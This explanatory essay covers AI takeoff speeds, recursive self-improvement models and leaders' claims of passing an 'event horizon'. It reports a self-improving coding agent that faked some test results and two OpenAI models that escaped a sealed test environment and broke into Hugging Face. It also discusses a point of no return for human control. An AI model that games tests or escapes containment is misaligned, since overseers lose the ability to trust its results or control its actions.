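# The middle and late stages of AI takeoff, and whether a point of no return divides them

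## What an AI takeoff is and what could divide it into stages

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long a takeoff would last, whether one has begun, and whether one will happen. They also refer to early, middle and late stages, usually without saying where one ends and the next begins. Many of them expect people to lose the ability to change the outcome at some point during a takeoff, but they disagree about when.

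The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of a takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls both terms "very slippery" in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore report different takeoff lengths, because the one who applies the label AGI to a weaker system dates the start earlier and so reports a longer takeoff.

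### Intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

Most discussion of AI takeoff builds on an idea that is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

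Good's argument needs a premise he didn't state. A machine that can design a better machine starts an explosion only if each gain in ability helps enough in finding the next. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, the process slows down. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a version of this premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

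In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument and gave the event its best-known name. He defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In his account, machines exceed human intelligence, progress becomes much faster, and the runaway goes "beyond any hope of control". He treated these as aspects of a single event, which might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Much of the later disagreement about stages comes from considering these aspects separately.

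Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the mechanism that Good described, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then improve their successors. An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in AI ability that this mechanism might produce. Recursive self-improvement with shrinking returns would not cause an intelligence explosion.

Even the mechanism's name, "recursive self-improvement", has no settled meaning, although it has caught on. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gathered dated quotations from Good onwards and found that most of the field's terms were coined once and never taken up again. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Clark, writing alone that month, called this the "maximalist"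 version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' own productivity speeds up and the speedup compounds.

The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* draws a different distinction. In the "easy" form, AI researchers replace human ones and train new models from scratch. In the "hard" form, an AI rebuilds its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. One commenter objected that self-improvement is a continuum, citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which by some accounts already writes most of the code used to improve it. It is unclear how far out of the loop people must be before this counts as recursive self-improvement. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that self-improvement has no exact starting time, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has "clearly begun in earnest",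 with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These durations are hard to apply without an agreed start and finish. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs neither and is based only on world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces in a year. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the first one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

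An economy that doubles in *n* years grows at an average rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, so a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, a doubling takes about 23 years, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff is very fast by any ordinary measure. Cunningham's collection includes the economist William Nordhaus's definition of the economic singularity as the time when growth crosses 20 percent a year. That is about one percentage point above the growth rate that marks a slow takeoff for Christiano.

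The term "slow takeoff" has misled people for years. Christiano uses it for a takeoff in which AI changes the world a great deal before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so large effects arrive earlier than they would in a fast takeoff. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggested "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, because readers might take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Christiano does not think so now. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

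There are few known historical cases of a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for them in estimates of world output going back to prehistory, keeping the four-to-one ratio but letting the number of years vary. It finds two apparent cases. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no earlier doubling on record in as few as 24,000. That change roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture, though the records for the period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because slower doublings led up to it. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first break of this kind in about five thousand years, which is a reason to ask for good evidence before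 expecting one but does not prove that it cannot happen.

The test is of limited use for working out which stage the world is in, because it can only be applied afterwards. A takeoff can be called "slow" only after output has grown by about 19 percent a year for four years, and "fast" only after output has doubled within a single year. By then, the events in question are well under way or over.

The other limitation is that world output measures AI's effect on the economy, which may lag far behind what AI can do. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this point in writing. Christiano argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would come first and would already transform the world, so the growth figures would show it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned of an intelligence explosion, expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI abruptly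 ended the world. He used vaccines as an example. People can already design one in a day, and approval and distribution take up nearly all the remaining time, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. If Yudkowsky is right, the test would classify the takeoff as fast, but only after everyone had died.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* make the same distinction using two terms. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and impact takeoff speed is how quickly its effect on the world increases. Christiano's test measures impact. If his present estimate for superintelligence is even roughly right, AI far above human level could exist before the test has a result.

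Cotra prefers a measure between these two, the pace of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. Believers in a fast takeoff expect AI to improve its own software for some months while the physical world looks much as before, and then to produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. Believers in a slow takeoff expect a similar feedback loop, but think it must also include factories, chips and robots, so it builds up over years and shows physical signs early. Many people who doubt the dangers expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down. In Cotra's terms, they expect no takeoff, even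 when they think AGI is close.

### Early, middle and late

None of these definitions specifies where the middle of a takeoff is. "Early", "middle" and "late" have no agreed meaning in the literature, so two writers who both say the late stage has begun may mean different things.

A working definition can divide an AI takeoff into stages by who does the work of improving AI. In the early stage, AI is a useful tool for its developers but does not clearly speed up its own development. In the middle stage, AI clearly speeds up its own development, but people still matter to the work and can redirect it. In the late stage, AI does most of the work and people contribute little.

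The definition of the late stage leaves open whether people can still redirect the work. A company's owners may do none of its engineering and still be able to close it, and the same might be true of people and a research effort run by AI. Including loss of control in the definition would assume the answer to a question that needs evidence. The drawback of leaving it out is that if people still did much of the research but could no longer stop or redirect it, because competition or theft of the technology had taken the choice away, their situation would fit neither the middle stage nor the late one. Whether that can happen is one of the main points in dispute.

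### Capability, speed and reversibility

A boundary between stages could mark a change in AI's capability, in the speed at which it improves, or in reversibility, meaning whether people can still change course. Superintelligence is a level of capability, and Nordhaus's 20 percent is a speed. Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse when they talk about timelines. They include the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the time when AI has taken over AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can for practical purposes no longer change the outcome. Of these three, only the point of no return is about reversibility.

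Milestones in capability, speed and reversibility can come at different times, as they can with running bamboo, which spreads by underground stems. If a gardener plants some to screen a fence, the capability milestone is the day it is tall enough to hide the fence, and the speed milestone is the spring in which it gains the most height. The reversibility milestone is the day its stems pass under the neighbour's patio, where nobody can dig them out. That may happen while the canes are still knee-high and growing slowly, so that the gardener sees nothing unusual. With a deep barrier around the roots, it may never happen, however tall and fast the bamboo grows.

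AI could also cross the three boundaries at different times. A system able to do every task in AI research might speed up progress only a little if computing power for experiments is scarce. AI progress might become several times faster while people are still able and willing to halt it. People might also lose the ability to influence the outcome while AI systems are still unimpressive. Vinge's single event is the special case in which all three boundaries are crossed at the same time, and anyone who treats the late stage as inherently irreversible assumes that case.

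Planners, safety researchers and regulators all need to know where the boundary lies. Planners need a definition of the event they are forecasting, and Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She defined full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". Safety researchers need the boundary to judge which methods still work. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* gives the example of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers now patch them in the next version and could continue to do so in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix them all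 before a system became too powerful to modify safely. Regulators need a boundary that an inspector could identify. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. To be useful, a rule must take effect before the point of no return, but not so early that it burdens ordinary software work.

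Writers hold five different views about the boundary between stages. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that the world is already past the event horizon, a metaphor from the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Others put the boundary at the point where AI can keep improving itself without much human help. A third group uses a series of milestones, each defined by what AI can do alone. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the important boundary is the point of no return, when people lose their influence over the outcome. Some writers hold that takeoff is a long acceleration with no natural divisions.

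## The view that the event horizon has been passed

The best-known claim that AI has already crossed a boundary is in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay Sam Altman (2025) posted on his blog on 10 June. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman doesn't define the event horizon or say when the world crossed it. Jeremy Kahn (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

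### Altman's essay

Altman thinks the part of the work that was least likely to succeed is done. The insights that led to OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3 were hard to reach, he writes, but they can support much more progress. He expects that progress to speed up further progress. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster, and the money AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful systems. Later, robots could build other robots, as well as the chip factories and data centres that AI needs.

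His evidence for the research loop is that scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive, which is their own impression and not a measured speedup of AI research. He then considers what would follow if AI made research ten or 120 times as fast, so that a decade's work took a year or a month, but he doesn't argue that the present loop will get there. He concedes that better tools are not the same as an AI that rewrites its own code without help, and calls them "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The robot loop did not exist when he wrote, and people would first have to build perhaps a million humanoid robots in the ordinary way.

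Kahn found support for Altman in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the AI researcher Jeff Clune built with the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it write and test programs. The agent takes a coding test, studies the logs of its attempts, makes one change to its own software and takes the test again. An archive keeps every working version, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, because a poor version can lead to a better one. After 80 generations, the agent's score on the coding test SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The gains survived when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the agent had improved the software around the model, not the model itself. It also faked some test results, which the researchers caught because they could see every change it made. The experiment is good evidence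 that a self-improvement loop can work, but not that people would be unable to stop one.

Altman believes that humanity has passed the event horizon but that the transition is gradual. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people soon treat each new wonder as routine. He describes progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

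Exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. A quantity that grows tenfold every year will be ten times as large next year and was a tenth as large last year, whatever the date. The curve's shape therefore gives no reason to put a horizon in 2025 instead of 2015 or 2035. Any horizon must come from something else, such as a change in what people can undo. A canoe drifting towards a waterfall speeds up smoothly, but past some point the paddler isn't strong enough to turn back.

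Altman seems to think people can still influence the outcome, because his proposals make sense only if they can. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as making AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not concentrated in any one person, company or country. The most coherent reading of the essay is that superintelligence is now certain to arrive but its consequences remain open. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. This objection is about where events are heading, so Mowshowitz could accept that the event horizon has been passed and still be alarmed.

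### Claims of a crossing and claims of an approach

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, used the metaphor before Altman did. On 23 February 2025 he posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*, he uses "singularity" to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in January 2026, he said, "We're in the singularity." Moments earlier he had said he didn't know what happens after the event horizon, as if it were still ahead. The news agency LaPresse (2026) reported that he also called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

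Musk's later statements don't form a clear sequence. In January 2026 he had said the singularity was under way, but the next month *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* (Ma, 2026) reported that he described it as a beginning. By July he was again writing "We are in the Singularity".

Demis Hassabis, who then ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has claimed only that the singularity is approaching. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by predicting that people would look back and realise they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity". He also said that AGI was "now on the horizon", meaning visible ahead, in a longer passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). He was less clear a few hours later, when he told Reed Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*,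 that for him the singularity "means the era that we're in". But he has consistently treated the outcome as open. At Stanford University in June, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for regulation quick enough to keep pace (McDowell, 2026). In August, Google published messages to its staff by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that getting the next steps right was critical.

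Altman made his strongest claim on 25 July 2026, when he said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026) quote Altman's remark in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* and argue that he is wrong.

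By August the claim had spread to news coverage of the whole industry. Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, concluded that the people building the most advanced AI increasingly believe the event horizon is behind them. That wording is Axios's own, and the article is a collection of remarks, not a poll. Among the leaders it cites, Altman and Musk say the singularity has arrived, Hassabis speaks of foothills, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is a much weaker condition than the creation of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

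All these leaders profit when investors and customers believe that AI is about to transform the world. Musk's January interview coincided with the close of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. In June, SpaceX's share offering made him the first trillionaire (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*). Hassabis made his "foothills" remark at the end of a product launch. These interests are a reason to give these leaders' word less weight, but they don't make the claim false, and the same people see unreleased models before anyone else.

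Musk's and Altman's track records are more informative than their motives. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, points out that Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. Altman has done better: he wrote in 2025 that the next year would probably bring systems able to find novel insights, and by August 2026 OpenAI had a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Still, correctly forecasting what AI can do doesn't show that anything has become irreversible.

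### The physics of event horizons

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary of the region from which light can never reach a distant observer. Whether light ever escapes depends on everything that falls into the black hole later, so the position of the horizon today depends on the whole future of spacetime.

In one thought experiment, a person floats in empty space while a vast spherical shell of intense light closes in from all sides. The shell's gravity has no effect inside it, and no warning can arrive before the light does. If the shell carries enough energy, a horizon forms at the centre and spreads outwards before the light gets there. Once the horizon has passed the person, they cannot escape, though the space around them is still flat and every instrument gives a normal reading until the light arrives.

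Someone falling into a large black hole also notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon. The danger comes from the difference in gravity between head and feet, which at the horizon shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun, the difference is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity. For the one at the centre of the Milky Way, which is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, it is roughly one ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. A traveller would cross that horizon unharmed and, within about a minute, reach the singularity, where general relativity predicts infinite curvature.

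The horizon is therefore distinct from the singularity and comes before it. Altman's statements of 2025 and 2026 are at least consistent with that order.

His picture of a crossing that felt "much less weird" than expected also fits the physics. But the calm of 2025 isn't evidence for or against his claim, because a traveller notices nothing either when crossing the horizon or when nowhere near a black hole. Taken literally, "we are past the event horizon" is a forecast that nothing anyone does later will lead back out, and productivity reports from a single year can't establish that.

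The metaphor fits less well for what happens after the horizon is crossed. Inside a black hole, every path ends at the singularity, and steering changes only how soon. Altman believes that steering could determine whether the outcome is good or bad, so in his view only the arrival of superintelligence can already be inevitable.

People also use the metaphor to mean unpredictability, since nobody outside a black hole can see past its horizon. Vinge and Musk both use the image this way, for a future that no one can predict. Altman's essay contains little of this idea. He gives dated forecasts and writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit".

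The largest mismatch between a black hole and AI is that what people believe and do can move the boundary in AI. A black hole's horizon is the same for every traveller, because nothing outruns light. The boundary in AI is more like the canoe's, which depends on the paddler's strength. If enough people conclude that nobody can stop AI development, they will stop trying, which will help make their conclusion true.

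### What "no escape" would mean for AI

If "no escape" means that halting AI development is physically impossible, the claim is currently false, because AI runs on chips in buildings that need electricity. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. People can't unlearn how to build these systems, so a halt would need continuing enforcement. That is true of every invention, so it doesn't mark a stage of a takeoff.

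Musk's version is political. He said in the January interview that he used to advise slowing AI down but had come to see this as pointless. He said he could be a spectator or a participant, but could not stop it. His interviewer, Peter Diamandis, gave China as a reason. Such rivalry is a serious obstacle to stopping, since anyone who stops alone may fall behind.

Later events show that the question is not settled, because a slowdown had gained influential support but had not yet happened. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts how in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly accused AI companies of risking human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and politicians began to discuss strict federal oversight, but OpenAI carried on.

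The commercial meaning of "event horizon" is the closest to Altman's own reasons. Companies and investors continue because they would lose money by stopping while AI is earning more each year. This describes their incentives well, but "event horizon" greatly exaggerates their situation. Stopping would be expensive but possible, and a run of losses, a tax or a new law could change the incentives, whereas nothing can weaken the pull of a black hole.

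### Replies to the claim

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of these speakers has defined "Singularity." He tries several definitions and finds that none fits the present. People have not merged with computers, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects around 2045. AI is not better than people at everything, and Marcus counted at most two tasks it could do among the ten he had earlier listed as tests for AGI. He also argues that AI is not beyond control. "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," he writes, and he blames greed for keeping it on. He describes the Hugging Face break-in as a drill that a person launched without the usual safeguards. Marcus doubts that any single moment will ever deserve the name, and he calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

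His complaint about definitions is right, and it applies to Altman's essay as much as to the podcast remark. His count of abilities is weaker evidence. It predates September 2026, when OpenAI announced, by Klainerman's account, that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even an accurate count would not refute the original claim, because a traveller crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity.

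The best answer to Marcus's point about control starts from his own explanation. If greed reliably keeps people from switching AI off, their ability to do so makes no practical difference, and greed itself prevents a return. Marcus can reply that laws have restrained profitable industries before. The dispute is then about whether governments will act in time, which his argument about the off switch does not settle.

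*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a narrower objection from Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson accepts that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity, but says the other part, an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

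Jackson is right that the break-in doesn't show that a singularity has begun. But AI development could pass a point of no return without any AI having its own goals. Companies competing to automate their research could reach a point where none of them dares to stop, even if every system did only what its owner asked. Halting an industry is also much harder than shutting down two models after a failed test.

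Klainerman, who studies the stability of black holes, gives the metaphor a more testable meaning. He uses the event horizon to mean the arrival of a system that can improve itself autonomously, and he doubts that anyone has built one. In his view, programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine improve parts of themselves within a framework that people designed, towards goals that people chose. He compares them with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but have not got them to sustain one another. By this standard, Altman doesn't claim in his essay that the event horizon has been passed, since he says that AI is not yet improving itself autonomously.

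## The view that the line is where self-improvement sustains itself

Klainerman's idea of an autonomous self-improving system resembles what Bostrom called the crossover in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, the point after which a system improves mainly through its own work rather than people's. The crossover is the clearest candidate for a line between the middle and late stages of a takeoff, because it depends on who is improving AI.

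Bostrom paired the crossover with a rule for how fast a system improves. Its intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from people, so it grows about as fast as companies can hire. Afterwards, it grows with the system's own ability. But recalcitrance may be rising too, so a system could do all its own research and still improve more slowly every year.

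Self-improvement that sustains itself can mean either that AI does most of the work, which is the crossover, or that the loop keeps speeding up without further help. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a given set of chips can do. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling A then effectively doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^p. This factor is usually less than two, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and share the same chips for experiments. But doubling A also uses up the easiest ideas, so the percentage gain from a given effort falls by a factor of 2^β.

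The percentage growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^p / A^β. Writing d for p − β, and c for a constant that sets the starting speed, gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+d)

The number d is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The time A takes to double is the integral of 1/(c·A^(1+d)) from A to 2A, which for any d other than zero is

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−d)) / (c·d·A^d)

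Each doubling of A multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−d). Doublings therefore get faster if d is above zero and slower if d is below zero. If d is zero, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the same threshold with an example that needs no calculus. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish them in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates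 as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and d is 0.25. Each doubling then takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times in months are 6, 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.0 and so on. These times form an infinite geometric series with a finite sum of 6/(1 − 0.84), or about 38 months.

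If d is −0.25 instead, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the first five take 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 and 12 months. The sum of these times has no limit as the doublings continue, so A keeps rising forever, but its growth rate keeps falling.

| Growth in A | d = 0.25 | d = 0 | d = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 19 months | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 256-fold | 28 months | 4 years | 8 years |
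| 4,096-fold | 33 months | 6 years | 18.5 years |
| About a million-fold | 37 months | 10 years | 82 years |

The cases differ by only about a year at first but by decades later, so someone watching the first few doublings might struggle to tell an explosion from a fizzle.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme case in 1985. He imagined that AIs took over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubled the speed of the research. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. This case corresponds to d = 1 in the equation above.

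### Why growth would stop short of infinity

When d is 0.25, the equation makes A infinite after 38 months. No real quantity of this kind can become infinite, so at least one assumption behind the equation must fail before then, and the date isn't a forecast. The equation could still describe the earlier growth well, as an exponential curve describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food.

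The assumption that d stays constant must eventually fail, because software has some best possible efficiency on given chips, and improvements become harder to find as it nears that limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, and that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. AI could then improve further, because human learning is limited by the brain's slow connections and the small amount of data a person gets in one life. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, they put the total room for improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten. They call this estimate a matter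 of guesswork, and it is the weakest number in their model.

Another assumption is that each gain helps with the next one immediately. In practice, after an AI finds a better training method, a company spends weeks or months training a new model with it before that model can begin its own research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A remains finite however large the gains become. For A to become infinite in a finite time, generation times would have to shrink toward zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do this, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't.

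Even if the generation time is always a month, the doubling time can shrink towards zero, provided each trip around the loop brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Such growth is faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. It cannot occur in the standard equation, because any d above zero leads to infinity in finite time. Ord finds that it becomes the default form of explosive growth once the model accounts for the length of the loop.

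He expects an explosion to have several phases. At first, AI progress is exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't fall any further, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as the technology nears its limits. Only the phase of falling generation times counts as acceleration under the growth condition.

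Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the returns at every later level of A. He counts a positive d as limited evidence for an explosion. He does not find the result reassuring about safety, because even if AI made research ten times as fast and there was no acceleration afterwards, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

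Ord also criticises what A measures. Many of these models track efficiency, or how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, and he calls a rapid rise in that number a "labour explosion". A company might run a million times as many researchers without any of them being cleverer. He treats such models as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden partly address this by converting gains in ability into numbers of researchers. In their model, software has doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They acknowledge that this conversion is speculative.

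### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson use the history of human AI research to estimate whether d is positive. They measure r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done to date doubles. If r is above 1, d is positive. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Estimating r from such a figure requires comparing it with the growth in research effort over the same period.

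The best data are for computer vision, where the estimate of r is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson guess that r is between about 1 and 4 when they count improvements in what AI can do as well as in its efficiency. They then lower this to between about 0.5 and 2, because part of the past progress came from a growing supply of chips. Within that range, self-improvement could either fizzle out or become explosive.

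Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure of 1.4 and make five adjustments. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy ideas that each increase in hardware makes available. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because many of the remaining easy ideas will be gone by the time AI takes over the research. Each adjustment is larger than the 0.2 by which the final figure exceeds 1. They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially.

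Their middle estimates give a d of only 0.05, a fifth of the value in the worked example. Each doubling would take about 97 percent as long as the one before, so the doubling time would halve only after 20 doublings. Even this assumes constant returns, whereas in their model r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. The loop would then be slowing down, even though AI was doing all the research and most of the possible improvement still lay ahead.

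They still expect AI progress to speed up sharply. They simulate a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its supply of chips stays the same. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that the company would make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and chips. Three such years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on a subject for a paragraph, from the first ChatGPT.

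Most of the three-year result comes from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and little from the loop. Davidson and Houlden think this jump would make software progress between two and 32 times as fast, with a middle value of eight. They also assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so an eightfold jump with no acceleration would produce about four years of progress in one year. Acceleration matters much more for the ten-year result, which also requires software to be far from its limits.

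A fizzle could be dramatic for the same reason. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9, so progress slows from the beginning, but the first doubling takes only three days. The first year brings about five years of progress at today's rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. For a government trying to respond, that first year would be little different from the start of an explosion.

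### The objection from fixed computing power

A common objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If a company suddenly had 900 times as much thinking but no more chips, most of its AI researchers might have to wait to test their ideas.

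The strength of the objection depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume it always can to some degree, so p stays at 0.3 in their middle case however many researchers there are. If the two are harder to substitute for each other, p falls towards zero as the workforce grows, because another million researchers add almost nothing when the chips are already in use. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, so d would turn negative and the loop would stop sustaining itself.

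Chips may also limit what better algorithms can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements seem to help only with more computing power. In the extreme case, a company with a fixed supply of chips could keep finding better algorithms without making its AI any more capable.

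Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. As training becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more tests, or run each test sooner, so the bottleneck eases as self-improvement continues. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more of these experiments than they used to, yet progress has continued. They also cite interviews by the forecasting project AI 2027, in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by only 40 percent.

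The need to train each new model from scratch seems to be a smaller obstacle. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, so some improvements go into shortening training runs. This changed the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year by about one percentage point.

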